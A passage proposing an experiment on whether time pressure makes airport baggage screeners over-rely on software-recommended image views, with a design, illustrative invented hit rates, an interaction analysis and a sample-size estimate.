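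An experiment could test directly whether time pressure makes screeners rely too much on a recommended view. Professional screeners would inspect bags under a short or a long time limit. Each bag would first appear in the original image, a good recommended view or a poor one, and screeners could switch to any other setting at any time.

To identify good and poor views, researchers would first show the threat bags to other screeners, each of whom would see any given bag in only one view. A view is poor if those screeners find clearly fewer threats in it than in the original, and good if they find more. Another group should confirm the choices, because some views will look unusually good or bad by chance. Finding no good views would be an important result for anyone building a recommender.

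Like the time pressure at a checkpoint, the time limit should apply to a series of bags, in this case a block of 50, rather than to each bag separately. It should also be set as a percentage of the time each person normally takes. Someone who averages 3.8 seconds per bag takes 190 seconds for 50 bags, so a short limit of 70% would allow 133 seconds and a long limit of 150% would allow 285. Researchers should report unjudged bags separately, because counting them as cleared would make the short limit look worse than it was.

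Only about 2% of bags should contain a threat. Across screeners, every threat bag should appear in all six combinations of view and time limit, but each screener should see it only once. Each display setting must also be equally common among threat bags and harmless ones, so that screeners can't use the choice of view to guess whether a bag contains a threat.

The researchers would record three outcomes:

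- Detection, meaning hits with a click on the threat, false alarms and d<sub>a</sub>.
- Switching, including which view the screener chose next and which was on screen at the decision.
- Time, divided between the opening view and later views, together with any time left at the end of the block.

Invented hit rates show the comparison that matters:

| Opening view | Long limit | Short limit |
|---|---|---|
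| Original, no recommendation | 80% | 70% |
| Good recommended view | 84% | 76% |
| Poor recommended view | 75% | 55% |

The poor view costs 5 percentage points with the long limit (80 − 75) and 15 with the short one (70 − 55). The key result is the difference between those costs:

(70 − 55) − (80 − 75) = 10 percentage points

Comparing only 75% with 55% would be misleading, because time pressure lowers detection even without a recommendation. The researchers should also check the result on the z scale used for sensitivity, where equal differences in hit rate can become unequal. Here the poor view still lowers detection more under time pressure, by 0.40 compared with 0.17.

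Greater harm from poor recommendations would support over-reliance only if the switching records showed that the extra misses came mainly from screeners who stayed in the poor view, not from those who returned to the original and still missed the threat. If hurried screeners follow recommendations more, they should also gain more from good ones, as they do in the table, where the benefit rises from 4 points to 6. If the benefit shrank while the harm grew, slower reading of unfamiliar images would be a more likely explanation.

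Unused time could help distinguish screeners who trusted the software from those who had no time to check it. A screener who cleared a bag in the poor view and finished the block with 20 seconds to spare could have checked the original, while one who ran out of time may have wanted to. Another group could see the same opening views but be told that a computer had picked them at random. If that group stayed in the poor views just as often, the cause would be the preset itself, not confidence in the software's advice.

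The experiment would have to be large because threats are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference in the example, the researchers would need roughly 630 threat judgements in each of the six combinations, a total of about 3,800. A screener who inspected 1,000 bags, which takes just over an hour at the normal pace, would see only 20 threats, so the study would need about 190 screeners. Raising the share of threats to 4%, a rate already used in threat image projection, would halve the number of screeners. The calculation treats every judgement as independent, but the same screeners and bags recur, so the real study would probably have to be larger.
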